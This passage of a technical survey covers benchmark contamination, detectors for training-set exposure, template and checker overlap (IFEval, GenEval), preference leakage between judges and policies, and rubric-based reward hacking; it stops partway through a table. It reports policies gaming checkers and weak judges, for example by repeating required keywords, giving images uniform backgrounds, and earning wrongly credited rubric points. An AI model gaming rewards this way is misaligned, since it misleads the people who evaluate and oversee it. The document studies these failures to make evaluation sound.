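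They also took models that were already good at reasoning and, as the last stage of training, fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Average scores rose by as much as 11.8 points, and most of the detectors did little better than guessing. The models had become more confident on similar questions they had never seen. So a developer could inflate a score considerably without leaving traces that these tests can find.

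**Prompts seen only during reinforcement learning.** Exposure is harder to detect when the policy is trained on the test prompts only in reinforcement learning, because it learns from its own answers and has no fixed text to memorize. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) finds that this training leaves much weaker traces than supervised fine-tuning on MATH-500 problems, even though the scores changed. Before reinforcement learning, accuracy on the problems chosen for training was 0.9 points higher than on the others. Afterwards it was 8.2 points higher (17.0% against 8.8%, 95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9). However, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports no significant difference in scores when benchmark questions were added only at this stage. Seeing prompts in reinforcement learning can therefore inflate a score, but it is unclear how often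 it does.

Newer detectors measure how varied a policy's answers are. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy solve a problem in fewer ways, especially for prompts it has trained on. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask the policy for a solution, show it that solution and ask for a different one. They then compare how uncertain the policy was at each point in the two solutions. If the two patterns of uncertainty are very similar, the policy may be stuck on a solution it learned in training. They report AUCs up to 30% better than those of earlier methods, which were close to guessing.

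*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the policy's answers. It samples many answers to a prompt, counts the edits needed to turn each answer into the one most like it, and averages the smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the policy was trained on the prompt. Across eight models, the method's average AUC was 70%, compared with 60% for the best older method and 51% for the method by Tao and colleagues, even though four of the eight models followed Tao and colleagues' setup.

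These averages need some caution because, for the four publicly released models, the seen prompts came from their training data and the unseen ones from other collections, including competition problems. A policy's answers to a hard problem may vary more whether or not it has seen the problem, so a detector might partly be separating easy problems from hard ones. On the four models that the researchers trained themselves, with seen and unseen puzzles of the same kinds, the average AUC was 68%, and one model's was only 57%.

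In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), existing detectors gave the right result in 201 of 335 cases (60%) and did worse on specialized post-training data. Much of the work on reinforcement learning uses mathematics and logic problems with answers that a program can check, so it provides less evidence about policies trained with a reward model to write good emails. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) may help fill part of this gap with a benchmark for detectors that covers supervised fine-tuning, training on preference pairs and reinforcement learning.

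### How much exposure a test could detect

A detector with an AUC of 70% is a poor guide to any single prompt, but it may still reveal that a model has trained on a large part of a benchmark. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how large that part must be. Let $e$ be the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. With $m$ items, the smallest share of seen items that the test has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is roughly

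$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 70% corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.74. On a 500-item benchmark, such a detector would probably detect training on 15% of the items. With 154 items, the model would have to have trained on about 27% of them. These figures assume that the average score on unseen items is known exactly, and the shares are larger if it has to be estimated from a limited number of new items.

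The formula is only a first approximation. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose how many items to test, it was badly off at small sample sizes in all nine cases that had passed their initial checks. Simulating the exact test in advance worked better, although it tended to overestimate the number of items needed. The rough calculation is still useful because it shows when a test has almost no chance of finding anything. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the tester's method and access, not as evidence that the training data is clean.

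### Separating familiarity from difficulty

If a model scores lower on new prompts, it may have seen the old ones before, or the new ones may be harder. To tell which, a tester needs new prompts that match the old ones and control models that have seen neither set.

The best matched items are a random sample of the benchmark that its creators wrote at the same time as the rest and kept private. Otherwise, someone has to repeat the original procedure as closely as possible, with the same sources, answer models, labeling rules and number of choices. Shihab and colleagues suggest checking the match by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from their text alone. If it succeeds, the sets differ in ways unrelated to what the suspect model has seen. In one of their experiments, all six comparisons failed this check because the seen and unseen text came from different collections.

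The control models could be models released before the benchmark, or models with open training data that somebody has searched. Older models are often weaker, and the difference in difficulty between the old and new items may not be the same for weak and strong models. It helps to use several controls, including some about as good as the suspect model.

Suppose the results look like this:

| | Public items | Matched new items | Drop |
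|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Clean control | 84% | 80% | 4 points |

The control's drop suggests that the new items are about 4 points harder. The remaining 8 points of the suspect model's drop are an estimate of how much familiarity helped. With 500 items in each set, and treating the four accuracies as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points either way. With 154 items in each set, it would be nearly 12 points, so the result would be compatible with no effect.

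A tester can also train a copy of a clean model on some of the public items. If the copy's score drops no more on the new items than the clean model's does, the test is too weak to show that a model is clean. If the copy's score drops much more, a small drop in the suspect model is much better evidence that it did not train on the items.

The same design could settle much of the uncertainty about the 40M model. Someone could write new multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU-Pro, add JudgeBench's instruction to repeat the letter, collect correct and incorrect answers, and then delete the instruction as Wang did. If the 40M model's score fell as much on the new questions as on the old ones, the cause would be its reliance on the format. If it scored much higher on the old questions than on the new ones even without the instruction, and reward models from other companies did not, JudgeBench's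 own questions would be far more likely to have been in its training data.

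## Training and testing on the same categories, templates or checkers

JudgeBench includes an instruction to repeat a letter five times. A reward model could learn this format without seeing any of JudgeBench's questions. Some evaluation suites consist almost entirely of reusable parts like this. Their creators write a short list of templates or categories, often with a program to check each one, and generate the prompts from the list. Other developers can generate training prompts from the same list.

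### One list, two sets of prompts

IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), is the best-known example. Zhou, Lu and colleagues built it to measure how well models follow instructions without paying people or trusting another language model to grade the answers. They wrote roughly 500 prompts, each containing at least one of 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words".

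A program can easily generate more prompts like these. It picks a template, such as "use at most N sentences", fills in a number, and adds the result to an ordinary request, perhaps for a packing list. The checker then counts the sentences in the answer. With 25 templates, 20 possible values for each and 1,000 ordinary requests, the program can produce 500,000 prompts with one constraint each. A developer could delete every IFEval prompt from that set and still train a policy on every type of constraint IFEval tests, using IFEval's own checkers to compute the reward.

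*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA built some of the training data for its Nemotron-4 340B model from IFEval's list. The model's IFEval score rose from 46.4 to 79.9 during post-training, according to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Much else changed between versions, so the rise doesn't measure what the list contributed. The final score was 2.1 points higher than Llama 3 70B's. With about 540 prompts, the margin of error on each score is more than three points, so the lead could come from chance, practice on the list or a better model.

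Developers have continued to train openly on the same kinds of constraints they test on. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on prompts with one to ten constraints derived from IFEval's list, and on 60,000 more that combine user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M with constraints from the same list. It also reports IFEval scores.

### Much lower scores on new constraints

AI2 tested its Tulu 3 models on a second set of prompts, IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution"), which is structured very similarly to IFEval but uses different constraints. *Tulu 3* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.3 and the 70-billion-parameter model 27.8. Meta's Llama 3.1 models of the same sizes scored 26.1 and 34.5. AI2 concluded that models generally overfit to IFEval.

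IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a larger test of the same kind. It adds 58 new constraints, covering areas such as counting, copying and sentence structure, to 300 user prompts that had never been public. People checked that each constraint made sense with its prompt. Tulu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

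Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap as evidence that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. Overfitting probably explains part of the 53.5-point gap, but the gap is not an estimate of inflation, because they also chose challenging constraints for IFBench. For example, keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than using a keyword three times, even for a model trained on neither task.

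The number of constraints per prompt can't explain the gap, because IFBench prompts tend to have fewer, which should make them easier. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of IFEval prompts have two or three constraints, while 15% of IFBench prompts have two and none has more.

As a control in the same paper, Wei and colleagues trained two models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone. Average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 points for one model and 7.9 for the other, compared with 3.2 and 1.6 on IFBench. A larger gain on IFEval than on IFBench is therefore not enough to show that a developer trained on IFEval's templates. However, the models' earlier training may have included IFEval-style prompts, and Wei and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

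### Changing the training list and keeping the test fixed

Familiarity is easier to separate from difficulty when the policy's training data changes and the test stays the same. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with IFTrain, a set of 29 further constraints that appear in neither benchmark. They added constraints to ordinary requests and trained with reinforcement learning, using checkers to compute the reward.

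In one experiment, researchers trained policies on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest when training included all 25, while the number of IFEval constraints made less difference to the IFBench score. The test prompts were the same throughout, so their difficulty can't explain this result. Training on IFEval's own templates improved the IFEval score more than it improved the ability to follow new constraints.

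They also varied the numbers in the templates. For "at most N sentences", the test used values from 1 to 20, and one policy trained only on values from 20 to 40. Policies trained on such separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than policies trained on the test's own range. Policies trained on a wider range that included the test values scored about as well as the latter, and often better. The policies with lower scores may have memorized particular numbers, but they may also have had little practice at keeping to small limits, because an ordinary answer may well satisfy "at most 30 sentences" without effort.

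In a third experiment, they left one IFEval category at a time out of training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or formatting barely affected it. The small effect of the last two looks like good transfer between categories, but the policy also had less to learn in them. Before this training, it already scored 94.2 on formatting and 82.9 on letter case, compared with 79.3 on keywords and 68.6 on length.

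Training on the full variety of constraints improved scores on both benchmarks. A version of Tulu 3 8B rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFTrain to teach basic skills, such as counting and copying, that a policy can reuse on unfamiliar constraints. On IFBench's constraints about words, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Policies also did better on both benchmarks after training on up to five or six constraints per prompt, more than either benchmark uses.

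A higher IFEval score did not always come with a higher IFBench score. A policy trained from the Llama 3.1 base model scored 88.2 on IFEval, four points below the Tulu policy, and 54.1 on IFBench, 9.5 points above it. It was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, which may be why it followed new constraints better.

The choice of benchmark also affects comparisons between training methods. Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, starting from the same Tulu model and using the same prompts and checkers for both. Reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher on IFEval but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench, or about four prompts. Reporting only IFEval would have made the advantage look much larger than it was on new constraints.

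### Another team's benchmarks

IFBench is a more independent test for a model trained on IFEval's constraints than for one trained on IFTrain's. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote the constraints for IFTrain and IFBench for the same project, then divided them between training and testing. Although the two lists have no constraints in common, both reflect the same researchers' idea of what it means to follow instructions precisely.

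Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, compared IFTrain with their own training set, LIFT-Train. It asks a policy to write a document from an outline and attaches constraints to individual sections, including requirements about content. The same generator produced the matching benchmark, LIFT-Bench, and the benchmark's scoring function also served as the training reward. Starting from Qwen2.5 7B, they obtained these scores:

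| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points, and LIFT-Train raised the LIFT-Bench score by almost 40. Neither helped much on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench, which came from other teams and use richer, partly subjective requirements. Goldstein and colleagues call LIFT-Train's gains of 0.9 and 0.3 points on these two benchmarks small improvements, but they are too small to be good evidence of broader ability. The gain of almost 40 points shows that the policy got much better at satisfying LIFT-Bench's scoring function, but it is very little evidence that the policy got better at following other instructions.

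Some of that improvement depended on the layout of the prompts. In a separate experiment with a larger Qwen model, training on prompts with outlines raised the score on LIFT-Bench's prompts without outlines from 60.4 to 80.5. Training on a mix of prompts with and without outlines raised it to 89.6. About two-thirds of the gain therefore carried over to the unfamiliar layout, with the generator and scoring function unchanged.

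When training and testing share a checker, training can also exploit anything the checker fails to measure. The IFEval and IFTrain checkers test whether an answer meets the constraints, but not whether it does what the user asked. When Goldstein and colleagues trained on IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some answers contained little more than the required words. Pyatkin and colleagues saw the same behavior in a policy that answered a word problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords over and over. The Tulu policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a general chat test, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 as its IFEval score rose.

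This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a higher reward without doing the intended task better. IFEval would not reveal it, because it misses the same failures as the training reward. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model to the checkers' reward, the policy scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 86.1 on IFEval, but only 30 on IFBench. Much of the 19-point gain on IFBench may therefore have come from sacrificing the quality of the answers, although differences in the training setup could also account for some of the drop.

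### Harm categories

The same overlap can occur in safety training, with harm categories instead of templates. Suppose a company lists ten kinds of harm, such as fraud and self-harm. It asks people to write harmful requests of each kind, labels answers according to the list, and uses the labels to train a safety classifier or a cost model (a reward model that scores how harmful an answer is). If it then writes new test prompts for the same ten categories, the test will measure how well the model applies that list.

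They won't show how it handles a kind of harm that nobody put on the list. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests in the listed categories and 50% of others, and a fifth of the harmful requests in real use fall outside the list, it will catch

$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 50 = 82$$

percent of them. The company's own test would still report 90%.

Companies can differ in how they define a category as well as in which categories they cover. Two companies may both list "self-harm" but disagree about whether a question on the maximum safe dose of a medicine counts. A classifier trained and tested under one company's definition has learned that definition, and it may do worse under the other's without being any less capable.

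To measure the effect of shared categories, a tester would have to train one classifier on every category and another on all but one, then compare their results on test prompts from the omitted category. Young's comparison of public and new prompts can't isolate this effect because the new prompts were also harder.

### Images: GenEval and Flow-GRPO

GenEval tests whether an image generator draws what a short prompt describes, such as four giraffes or a bench to the left of a bear. Its 553 prompts combine 80 kinds of object with a few colors, counts and positions. The checker finds each object with an object detector, identifies its color with another model, and works out positions from the objects' coordinates. In *GenEval* (2023), the checker agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%.

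Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used this checker as a training reward. The policy was an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They produced its training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and chose the mixture according to how badly the generator did on each category. About 40% of the training prompts were about positions, where it did worst. The reward gave partial credit. For counting, it was

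$$r = 1-\frac{|N_{\text{drawn}}-N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}},$$

so drawing three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75.

Liu and colleagues removed test prompts from the training set, including versions that named the same two objects in the opposite order. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, found none of the 553 test prompts among the 33,199 distinct training prompts, so the removal worked. But training and evaluation still used the same templates, objects and checker.

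The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, higher than GPT-4o's 0.84. Liu and colleagues also ran several tests further from the training data:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 20 kinds of object left out of training | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| T2I-CompBench++, left, right, above and below | 0.29 | 0.54 |
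| T2I-CompBench++, numbers of objects | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| T2I-CompBench++, color | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| T2I-CompBench++, shape | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are much better than a policy could get by memorizing prompts. Most of the gain carried over to new objects, and some of it to larger numbers. T2I-CompBench++ comes from another team, and Liu and colleagues describe its objects and relationships as substantially different from those in training. But *dFlowGRPO* (2026), which applies a related method to another generator, attributes its own gain on T2I-CompBench++ to color, spatial and number prompts that resemble GenEval's. The table partly supports that explanation. Spatial relations improved most, while texture, which GenEval doesn't test, fell slightly. However, shape improved even though GenEval doesn't test it either.

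Zhang and Liu tested more directly whether seeing a prompt in training matters. They trained the same generator on spatial relations, using 60 of the 80 kinds of object. After 78,000 training images, success on prompts with two familiar objects had risen from 17% to 53%. It was 53% both for the 50 prompts that had appeared in training and for the nine that had not. On prompts with two unfamiliar objects, success rose from 17% to only 40%. Roughly a third of the gain therefore depended on practice with those objects, while having seen the exact prompt made no measurable difference. This was a single training run with only nine unseen prompts of familiar objects, but it suggests that deleting matching prompts from data like this would hardly change the score.

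### What the image checker missed

The policy can also learn which images the detector accepts. Asked for a purple bear, the original generator draws a toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear and marks wrong. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhang and Liu found that this version draws the animal, as the detector requires, but gives every image the same pale background. The versions with and without the penalty both score 0.95 on GenEval. On an automatic measure of image quality, the version with the penalty scored 4.01 and the one without it scored 2.77, compared with 4.07 for the original generator.

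Even with the penalty, longer training may make this worse. *GDRO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, compares two stages of a Flow-GRPO run. The GenEval score rose from 0.85 to 0.89, but a score with the paper's own correction for reward hacking fell slightly, from 0.476 to 0.464, and the images became almost flat drawings.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared GenEval's checker with 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators and found a different problem. The checker's detector, which had learned from an older collection of photographs, often failed to recognize objects in newer generators' images. For example, it missed a dining table that people could see clearly. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was older than the benchmark, the checker's score was within about three points of the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the checker gave 75.4% and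 people gave 93.1%.

None of the eight generators was tuned with Flow-GRPO, so the audit gives no human score to compare with Flow-GRPO's 0.95. But the checker underrated Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger relative of Flow-GRPO's starting model, by 7.4 points, which makes a gain on this checker hard to interpret. If it underrated the starting model by about as much, the policy could have gained seven of its 32 points just by drawing objects in a way the detector recognizes. Better placement of objects is a good candidate to explain the rest, since the score on T2I-CompBench++'s spatial prompts nearly doubled.

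Comparisons with other generators are more seriously affected. The checker scored Flow-GRPO at 95% and Gemini at 75.4%, but people accepted 93.1% of Gemini's images. Most of the 20-point gap could come from the checker rejecting correct images from Gemini, which never trained on it.

Kamath and colleagues also built a replacement benchmark with 800 prompts. Half of its 40 objects come from outside the detector's original list, and each prompt specifies up to ten details. According to human judges, the best generator got every detail right on 35.8% of prompts. As with IFBench, a lower score here would reflect harder prompts as well as unfamiliar ones.

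### When a shared list is legitimate

Training and testing on the same list of categories or rules is legitimate when the list covers everything the claim is about. Suppose a bank's letters must follow twelve rules on length, layout and wording. The bank should train and test its letter-writing model on all twelve, using new customers' requests and the full range of allowed values in the test. Adding a thirteenth rule would make the test harder but no more relevant. Similarly, a platform with a fixed content policy can train and test a classifier on its own harm categories if it claims only that the classifier enforces that policy.

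Developers who train a policy on IFEval's templates can fairly claim only that it obeys those 25 kinds of constraint. To claim that it follows instructions better in general, they need results on constraints they did not use in training, preferably from a list somebody else wrote.

Even with a complete list, the checker can be wrong. A letter might pass all twelve of the bank's checks without answering the customer's question, so somebody still has to read a sample of the letters.

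## Using the same or a related judge for training and evaluation

Reading letters takes staff time, so the bank might use a judge instead. A judge can assess things that a word-counting program can't, such as whether a letter answers the customer's question. But judges tend to give higher scores to answers with certain features, such as headings or a confident tone, even when those features don't make the answer better. If the same judge helps to train a policy and then evaluates it, the policy can score higher just by producing more of those features.

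The judge's preferences can reach the policy through example answers, preference labels or rewards. If developers fine-tune the policy on answers that the judge model wrote, the policy also learns their style. Training on the judge's preference labels makes the policy more likely to write in the style that the judge chose. During reinforcement learning, the policy has many chances to produce features that the judge overrates, and the rewards reinforce them.

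If the policy has learned to begin with a list of key points because the judge gives lists higher scores, it will also do so on new prompts, and the judge will reward them again.

### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for inflated scores that a judge gives a policy because the policy learned from that judge or a related model. To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one on each set of answers. They started from a version without instruction tuning so that the policies wouldn't already have another model's style. All three large models then judged the policies against each other on Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

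Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the policy that learned from model $i$. For two models $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right), \qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \qquad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}.$$

Each fraction compares a judge's win rate for its own policy with the average of the two judges' win rates for that policy. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini compared their two Mistral 7B policies on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o gave its own policy a win rate of 55.1% and Gemini gave it 36.8%, so GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own policy 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The mean of 19.9% and 16.9% is 18.4%.

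In this case each judge picked its own policy as the winner. When two policies are about evenly matched, the score is close to the number of percentage points by which the judges disagree, which is 18.3 here. The score doesn't estimate how much either judge inflates a result. If the true win rate were halfway between the two figures, each judge would overstate its own policy's win rate by about nine points, but one judge could also account for the whole disagreement.

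| Judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen 2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The scores are high for both pairs that include Gemini and near zero for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero could mean that neither judge favors its own policy. It could also mean that both judges favor the same style, in which case replacing one with the other would not reveal the bias.

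Li and colleagues also asked three people to compare the policies' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the majority vote, Gemini was the most biased toward its own policy, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. Gemini may therefore account for much of the leakage in the table, though 100 questions is a small sample.

The judges did not seem to recognize the answers they favored. When Li and colleagues asked each judge to identify answers from the policy that had learned from it, the judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. But a small text classifier identified which of the three policies had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the policies had clearly learned distinctive patterns.

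Some of those habits are superficial. In a follow-up, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping the content. The leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. The remaining leakage could come from the content of the answers or from stylistic traces that the rewriting missed.

### Leakage when the prompts are new

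Li and colleagues then varied how the policy learned from the judge. These results are for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini or their relatives as judges:

| What the policy learned from | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Answers by a policy that had copied the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Answers by a policy that had copied the judge, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
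| Answers by a model from the judge's series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Answers by a model from another series in the judge's family | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| The judge's preference labels, with direct preference optimization | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four example answers in the prompt, with no training on them | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

The second and third rows are the most informative for anyone trying to separate training from evaluation. They show the "inheritance" setting, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of Mistral on new answers written by a policy that had already copied the judge. The new policy never trained on the judge's own text, but its leakage score was still 19.3% when the prompts were the same as in the first round and 22.3% when they were different.

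New prompts alone therefore did not remove the leakage. The three-point increase could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that new prompts make leakage worse. Both sets of prompts came from UltraFeedback, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with prompts from another source. But if the leakage comes from a general style of answering, there is little reason to expect prompts from a new source to remove it.

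The score was much lower with direct preference optimization (5.2%) than with fine-tuning on the judge's answers (23.6%). The starting policy had learned from answers written by people, and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between two existing answers to each prompt. Such a choice conveys much less about the judge's style than a full answer does. The score may not be as low for every preference dataset. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 both graded the answers and wrote some of them, so training on its preferred answers could transfer more of its style.

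How closely the judge is related to the copied model also matters. Leakage fell to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged policies that had copied GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and to 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them. The older judges may have less in common with the newer models, but they may also be less consistent, which would bring the win rates they produce closer to 50% and lower the leakage score.

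Diluting the judge's answers in the training data reduces leakage only gradually. Li and colleagues mixed them with human-written answers or answers from many other models, varying the judge's share from 10% to 70%. The score rose with that share, and they found no clear threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

The effect is harder to see on public leaderboards. AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, where people vote on the answers. Vicuna was trained on GPT models' answers, so leakage could explain the difference. But the difference is small, is based on only three models, and could also come from the leaderboards using different questions.

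### Rewards from a judge with a rubric

During reinforcement learning, developers can try to limit how much a judge's preferences affect the reward by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A medical rubric might require an answer to name a drug's main side effect and say when to call a doctor. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

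Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a policy can gain from a judge's mistakes in applying such a rubric. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

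Every 25 training steps, they looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three reference judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

If the training judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the reference judges unanimously reject 78 of them, the exploitation rate is 39%. This measure is conservative because a credit does not count as wrong if even one reference judge makes the same mistake as the training judge.

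With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using larger policies with the weak judge made little difference in medicine, where the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

This was hard to predict from the weak judge's error rate before training. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science, according to the panel's majority vote. Training rewards the policy for anything the judge credits, so wrong credits make up a much larger share of the credits gained during training than of the original ones.

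The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting worse, because the policy may run out of real improvements while the judge keeps making mistakes, so that mistakes account for more of the new credits. To check, Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end. The weak judge's policy does seem to have become worse, even though its training reward kept rising.

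Running three expensive reference judges throughout training isn't always practical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much the answers' probability under the policy fell when the rubric was removed. The drop should shrink as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this measure's correlation with the reference judges' scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving midway through training, at about the time those scores peaked.

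They also sorted 53,447 cases in which the training judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had not said outright, and in 29% it accepted something related but not specific enough. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Two judges can therefore differ greatly in accuracy and still tend to make the same kinds of mistake.

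### The same judges without the rubric

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can give a misleading evaluation if the rubric leaves out something important. In the medical run with the strong training judge, the three reference judges compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

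The trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics partly explain this, because about 90% of their weight was on including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on being correct or avoiding something. As training continued, the answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

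The reference judges' verdicts without the rubric aren't ground truth either, since a doctor might prefer a long, complete answer to a short one. But the drop in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, and an evaluation with the training rubric would have shown a clear improvement. A new judge therefore gives only limited protection if it uses the training rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so some differences between runs could be due to chance. The reference judges may also share some mistakes with the training judges, although on individual criteria the reference judges agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

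### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence and tested a way to reduce it. Their training judge was also GPT-4o-mini, and their reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, and cost is a common reason for training with a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to questions outside the training set.

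On the hard version of HealthBench, the training judge's and reference judge's scores both rose until around step 240, when the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, a science test, the reference judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Some ResearchQA prompts were also in the training data, but Yang and colleagues report results only for the 368 that weren't, so training on the test prompts doesn't explain the divergence.

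A difference in strictness doesn't explain why the two scores diverged either. If the training judge gave every answer 30 points too many, they would still rise and fall together. But the reference judge could have a bias that grows as the answers change. If it penalized long answers, for example, its score might fall as the answers got longer, even if they were just as good. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference judge's errors might change with the policy, but they found that the policy's later answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports the reference judge's lower scores.

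Rubric Dropout leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only when that criterion is present. All answers compared for a prompt get the same reduced rubric, so the comparison stays fair. The evaluation uses the full rubric.

These are the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

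| Training | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
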